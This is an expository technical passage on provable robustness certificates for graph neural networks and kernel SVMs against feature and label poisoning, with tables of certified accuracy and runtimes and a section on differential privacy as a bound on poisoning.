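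In a very wide network, training changes each weight so little that the network behaves like a method with a fixed kernel. This neural tangent kernel is

Qᵢⱼ = E[∇f(i)·∇f(j)],

where ∇f(i) lists the slopes of node i's score with respect to all the weights, and E is the average over random starting weights. The kernel value is large when changing the weights to raise one node's score also raises the other's. A network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer then makes the same predictions as an SVM with kernel Q and no offset b.

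For a GNN with one hidden layer and no ReLU, Qᵢⱼ is twice the dot product of the two nodes' features after two rounds of averaging over neighbours. The edges therefore affect only the kernel, and the rest of the problem is an ordinary SVM.

### Certifying against poisoned features

In this certificate, the attacker can change the features of some nodes by a limited amount and wants the retrained model to misclassify a particular test node. Each labelled node belongs to one of three groups, which are margin support vectors, error support vectors and reserve points. The 2012 attack's gradient was valid only while every point stayed in its group, but a certificate has to cover every possible assignment of nodes to groups. For 20 labelled nodes, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, assignments.

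Gosch and colleagues describe each node's group with two yes-or-no variables. One of them, sᵢ, appears in the constraints

αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ) and uᵢ ≤ M sᵢ,

where αᵢ is the node's weight, uᵢ is the distance by which it clears the margin, and M is a constant large enough not to exclude any relevant solution. If sᵢ = 1, the node may lie beyond the margin but must have zero weight. If sᵢ = 0, it may have weight but cannot clear the margin. With every condition in linear form, the attacker's task becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Standard software can solve such programs by ruling out many groupings at once. The node is safe if the program's lowest score for its original class is above zero.

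The conditions multiply kernel entries by weights, and the entries change when features change, so the researchers had to approximate to make the conditions linear. They calculated a range for each entry and assumed an attacker could choose every entry separately within its range. A real attacker cannot do this, because altering one feature changes many entries together. The method may therefore fail to certify a safe node, but it never certifies an unsafe one. In tests with gradient attacks, the proven limits were close to the actual damage for small feature changes and less close for large ones.

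In one experiment, the attacker could slightly alter the features of every labelled node. All the GNNs still had higher certified accuracy (the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and provably safe) than a network that ignored the edges. When the attacker altered unlabelled nodes in artificial graphs, extra edges raised certified accuracy against small changes but lowered it against large ones.

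### Certifying against flipped labels

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, adapted the method to an attacker who changes labels. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so it stays fixed. Because each label is either +1 or −1, they could also write every product in the conditions exactly as linear constraints. If this certificate rejects a node, there is an attack that changes the node's prediction.

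Certificates have been calculated for single nodes and for whole test sets. The difference matters because an attacker who poisons the training data has to choose one set of false labels for all the test nodes.

Suppose A and B have the label +1 and D has the label −1. If the penalty C is small enough, all three have the maximum weight C, and a test node's score is C times the sum of its kernel values with A, B and D, each multiplied by that node's label.

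| Test node | Kernel values with A, B, D | Original score | A flipped | B flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1, 1 | 3C | −3C | C |
| U | 1, 3, 1 | 3C | C | −3C |

Flipping one label can change either node's prediction, so neither prediction can be certified individually. But no single flip can change both, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction stays unchanged.

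The next table gives collective results for graphs reduced to two classes, with 20 labelled nodes and 50 test nodes. It shows the average share of predictions that no attack could change.

| Labels flipped | GCN, Cora-ML | No edges, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 66.0% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 38.8% | 35.6% | 42.0% |
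| 6 | 41.6% | 34.4% | 21.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 17.2% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

On the political blogs graph, going from two flips to six barely helped the attacker. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other graphs and could not explain them. One possible reason is that a few flips make the model predict the same class everywhere, which changes about half of its predictions. To change the rest too, the attacker would have to make the model reverse all its original predictions.

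The guarantees for single nodes were much weaker. With four flipped labels on two-class Cora-ML, no model had any safe nodes. With one flip, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, a GNN that spreads information over a wider neighbourhood, and 22.7% for the network without edges. The ranking of the GNNs varied by dataset.

With more classes, a single false label could do more damage. On six-class Citeseer, with 120 labelled nodes, a GCN had 66% accuracy before any attack. Its certified accuracy was 10.7% against one flipped label and zero against two. Removing the ReLU raised certified accuracy to 35.3% and 9.3%, respectively. Since the certificate is exact, most of the nodes that the GCN classified correctly were vulnerable to a single false label.

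### How long certification takes

Solving the integer programs takes most of the computing time. The number of yes-or-no variables depends on the number of labelled nodes and classes, not on the size of the whole graph. Solving them was therefore feasible for a two-class graph with 72,806 edges and only 20 labels.

| What the attacker changes | Graph | Labelled nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Cora-ML, two classes | 20 | Seconds to a minute per node |
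| Features | Cora-ML, seven classes | 140 | A minute to 10 hours per node |
| Labels | Cora-ML or Citeseer, two classes | 20 | Seconds to minutes per node |
| Labels | Citeseer, six classes | 120 | 1 to 30 minutes per node |
| Labels (collective) | Cora-ML, two classes | 20 | 4.2 hours on average, up to 3 days |

For the smallest tests, trying every combination of labels might be faster than the integer program, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call this infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are only about a million ways to label 20 nodes with two classes. If retraining an SVM on 20 points takes a millisecond, trying them all takes about 17 minutes and gives both kinds of certificate. The integer program becomes useful with more labels and classes. On Citeseer, three flips already allow about 35 million combinations.

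The exact label certificate was too slow for seven-class Cora-ML, so Sabanayagam and colleagues built a faster approximate version. It finds the lowest score an attacker could give the predicted class and the highest score they could give each other class, as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately on each one. On Citeseer, its certified accuracy was never more than 0.6 percentage points below the exact figure. On Cora-ML, it took about 20 minutes per node on average, and up to six hours in rare cases. Even with this version, the researchers put the practical limit at graphs the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer.

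### What carries over to ordinary networks

For a kernel SVM, both certificates hold with certainty. They cover individual predictions, unlike the 2017 damage bound for filtered data, which limits the average loss. For a GNN of finite width w, the scores differ from those of the matching SVM by at most a constant times

ln w / √w,

with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. This expression is 0.52 for a width of 64, 0.22 for 1,000 and 0.014 for a million. Nobody has worked out the constant, so the bound cannot tell an owner how wide the network has to be.

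For a GCN of ordinary width, the certificate is therefore a prediction of the model's behaviour, not a proof. An owner who needs a proof could use the kernel SVM itself instead of the GNN.

Neither kernel certificate covers changes to edges, which Metattack uses to poison GNNs. Gosch and colleagues list only one earlier poisoning certificate for node classification, which uses randomised smoothing and covers attackers who add new nodes with their own edges.

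### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved that a model trained with differential privacy resists a small amount of poisoning of any kind. This protection can cover poisoned edges if each edge counts as a record, and it also covers features and labels if a record includes them.

With δ = 0, privacy budgets add up over changed records as they do over one person's edges, so changing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). The expected value of any nonnegative measure of damage, such as the error rate, also grows by at most this factor. The table uses ε = 0.1 and an expected error of 5% without poisoning.

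| Changed records | Largest factor | Highest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 13.6% |
| 50 | 148 | No useful limit |

An attacker needs to change at least seven records to double the expected error. With 30 or more changed records, the guarantee no longer rules out an error of 100%. These numbers do not depend on the size of the dataset, so seven records can be 7% of a dataset of 100 or 0.07% of one with 10,000. In a graph, the limit quickly becomes meaningless. Changing 5% of Cora's edges means changing 271 records, which multiplies the limit on the expected error by about 600 billion at ε = 0.1.

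If δ is above zero, the limit on the error rate under attack is slightly higher. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 0.1, it rises by about 0.02 percentage points for 10 changed records and 1.4 points for 50.

This guarantee needs no integer program and no repeated predictions, because all the randomness is in training. The main drawback is lower accuracy. For the private SVM with C = 0.0001 and 10,000 training images, going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 0.016 to 0.16, while no score could exceed 1. The guarantee covers only the average over the random noise, so a particular trained model may do worse.

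Ma and colleagues tested the theorem's bound by using gradient descent to attack private versions of two linear models, logistic regression and ridge regression. On 317 artificial points with ε = 0.1, the average test loss was 0.60 when the attack could change 10 points and 1.79 when it could change all of them. Under the theorem, the loss could have grown by a factor of more than 10¹³ in the second case. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too loose because it doesn't account for how the particular model learns, or that their attack was too weak.

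Private training did not stop larger attacks. In a test with ε = 1 on a dataset of 1,598 red wines, the attacker tried to make the model give one of the worst wines a high score. Changing 100 records (6.3% of the data) moved the wine's predicted score substantially towards that target.
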